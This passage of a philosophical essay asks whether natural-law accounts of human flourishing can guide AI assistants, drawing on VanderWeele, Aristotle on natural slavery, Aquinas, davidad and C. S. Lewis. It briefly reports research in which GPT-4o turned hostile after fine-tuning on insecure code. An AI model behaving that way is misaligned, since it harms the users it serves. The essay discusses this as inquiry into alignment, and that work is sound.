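The choice of dimensions also affects the scores. Five of them come from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who looked for goods that nearly everyone wants for their own sake. He added financial stability because it helps secure the others. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing, not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a seventh dimension, partly because of research by the Barna Group, an organisation that studies faith and culture. Without faith, o3's overall score rises from 72 to about 78.

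An atheist may find the seventh dimension arbitrary, while Aquinas would have thought a list without God left out the ultimate end. A defender of the flourishing standard can rightly reply that people disagree about medicine too, and that they disagree much less about health, friendship and knowledge than about God. But an assistant has to answer both monks and atheists, and it can't work out which of them is mistaken just from knowing that one must be.

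The best reply is that an assistant can often leave the choice to the person it is helping. It can tell a novice what monastic life is like without ranking that life above marriage. This works as long as people's choices seem reasonable. In Martin's case, the assistant either respects what he says he wants or acts on someone's interpretation of his good, which reopens the dispute about preferences. VanderWeele's first criterion raises a similar problem, since goods that nearly everyone wants are also widely shared preferences.

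Evolution gives a further reason to distrust the interpreters. According to Dale and Saad, solving the alignment problem requires answering evolutionary debunking arguments, that is, arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. For instance, people may feel that they owe more to relatives than to strangers because that feeling helped their ancestors' genes spread, as it would have done whether or not people really owe relatives more.

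Evolution gave us inclinations to cruelty and revenge, but natural law theorists do not infer that revenge is good for us. They must therefore use something besides inclination to tell which inclinations to trust. They could argue that our inclinations ought to be a fair guide to our good if the human good depends on human nature and evolution shaped that nature, but they would still need a way to exclude the bad ones.

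### Shuttles that weave by themselves

Aristotle gives the clearest example of what can happen when the interpreters get a nature wrong. In the first book of the *Politics*, he says that a household needs both lifeless and living tools, just as a helmsman has a rudder and a lookout. He adds that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, like the self-moving tripods that Hephaestus made for the gods, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

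This could be an argument for building better shuttles, but Aristotle goes on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, they can follow reasoning but do not have reason themselves, and they are better off under a master, as tame animals are. His argument includes every step from kind to end to value, since a natural slave's end is to serve, a good one serves well, and slavery is even supposed to benefit him.

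Aristotle's premise that some people are slaves by nature was false, and he had evidence against it. He says that nature intends to give slaves and free men different bodies, but admits that it often fails. He also concedes that people enslaved after defeat in war may not be slaves by nature. Later in the *Politics*, he recommends offering all slaves freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if slavery is good for them. The people who interpreted the slaves' nature also profited from their work.

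Ober and Tasioulas call Aristotle's views on slavery grotesquely mistaken but think the framework survives them, because our beliefs about human nature can be corrected, especially by people from other times and places. The defence is reasonable, since one can object to slavery on the grounds that slaves have the same nature as their masters. But the framework did not produce the correction by itself, because somebody had to listen to slaves, or at least notice that they reasoned as well as anyone.

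Ober and Tasioulas take natural slavery as a warning against using beings with intellectual abilities like ours as mere instruments. They advise against creating such beings and recommend making tools instead. This may be enough for present systems, but "tool" was also Aristotle's word for a slave. If developers built a system that could suffer, calling it a tool would not make it one, and the companies that sold its services would have the same motive to misread its nature that slave-owners had. Martin would make the opposite mistake if he canceled dinner because he thought the assistant would be lonely without him. He would be giving up a real companion for the sake of feelings that nobody has shown to exist.

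### From a standard to a reason

If the developers of Martin's assistant settle on a sound account of his good, they have a standard for judging the assistant, but the assistant does not yet have a reason to meet it. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is wider here than when people decide about their own good, because the assistant writes the messages but the good at issue is Martin's.

A natural law theorist might hope that knowledge would close the gap. A system that worked from a list of approved values could exploit mistakes in the list, but one that understood what people are and what they need would see the point of helping them. On this view, it would be like a driver who understands why a speed limit exists and doesn't need a policeman to enforce it. Followers of Aquinas can add that truth and goodness are convertible, meaning that whatever exists is, to the extent that it exists,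 both knowable and good.

But Aquinas also says that truth is the object of the intellect, while the good is what appetite tends towards. A con artist may understand loneliness better than Martin's sister does, but lack the wish to help and use that understanding to take Martin's savings. If the assistant has no appetite, even perfect knowledge of human beings would give it nothing to pursue.

The AI safety researcher known as davidad is more hopeful. In *Dialogue*, an online discussion of whether machines can discover goodness, he claims that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models came to grasp what goodness is, and no longer merely mirror human values. He once believed that a system superior to humans in every kind of thinking would also be morally superior. He later changed his mind because of programs such as AlphaZero, which excels at board games but has no morals, and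 concluded that a system can have intellectual ability without moral ability. He now thinks recent models fit his original view better.

Recent models may well discuss ethics more sensibly than earlier ones. This is good evidence that they can distinguish good answers from bad, but weaker evidence about how they will act. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile by training it on insecure code, though this training presumably did not remove its ability to recognize kindness.

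It does not matter that a simple tool has no reason to serve its purpose. A bridle has no reason to control the horse, but riders manage well enough because its behaviour depends so little on the bridle itself. An assistant that acts on its own for weeks is different because its makers cannot check everything it does, and they need it to keep helping Martin in situations they never foresaw. An argument about human nature cannot give it the disposition to do so, whether or not we call that disposition a reason. Developers have to test whether their training has produced it.

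### Grown birds and poultry-keepers

An assistant that talks to Martin every evening will also influence what he comes to want, and its developers may influence millions of people in this way. C. S. Lewis worried about this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and listed examples of it from Babylonian, Norse, Chinese and other sources in an appendix.

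Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations would value. He argued that if these "Conditioners" no longer believed in the Tao, they would have no standard for choosing and would follow whatever impulses they happened to have. He compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to a poultry-keeper who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about.

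Lewis makes a good case that power over later people's values is power over those people. It is less clear that belief in the Tao separates the teacher from the poultry-keeper. Someone who believes in it could still drug children into virtue, and someone who doesn't could teach them by giving reasons, answering their questions and letting them disagree. Lewis would say that the nonbeliever has no ground for preferring to teach this way, only a liking for it. But a mother who loves her son doesn't usually need a theory of value to decide not to deceive him, and it is hard to see why lacking one makes her love a worse motive.

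Someone still has to decide how much of our present morality to pass on. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) contrasts a machine that obeys a person or an institution, within limits such as the law, with one whose values develop and might drift away from anything we would recognise as moral. It proposes keeping a few fundamental values fixed, together with some means of correcting mistakes, and letting everything else change as our understanding improves.

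Choosing what to keep fixed requires the same judgments about human nature that Aristotle got wrong. If the Athenians of his day could have fixed the values of all later generations, they would probably have included acceptance of slavery. They might have done less damage by fixing only a rule that people can challenge what others say about their nature, provided that slaves could use it too.
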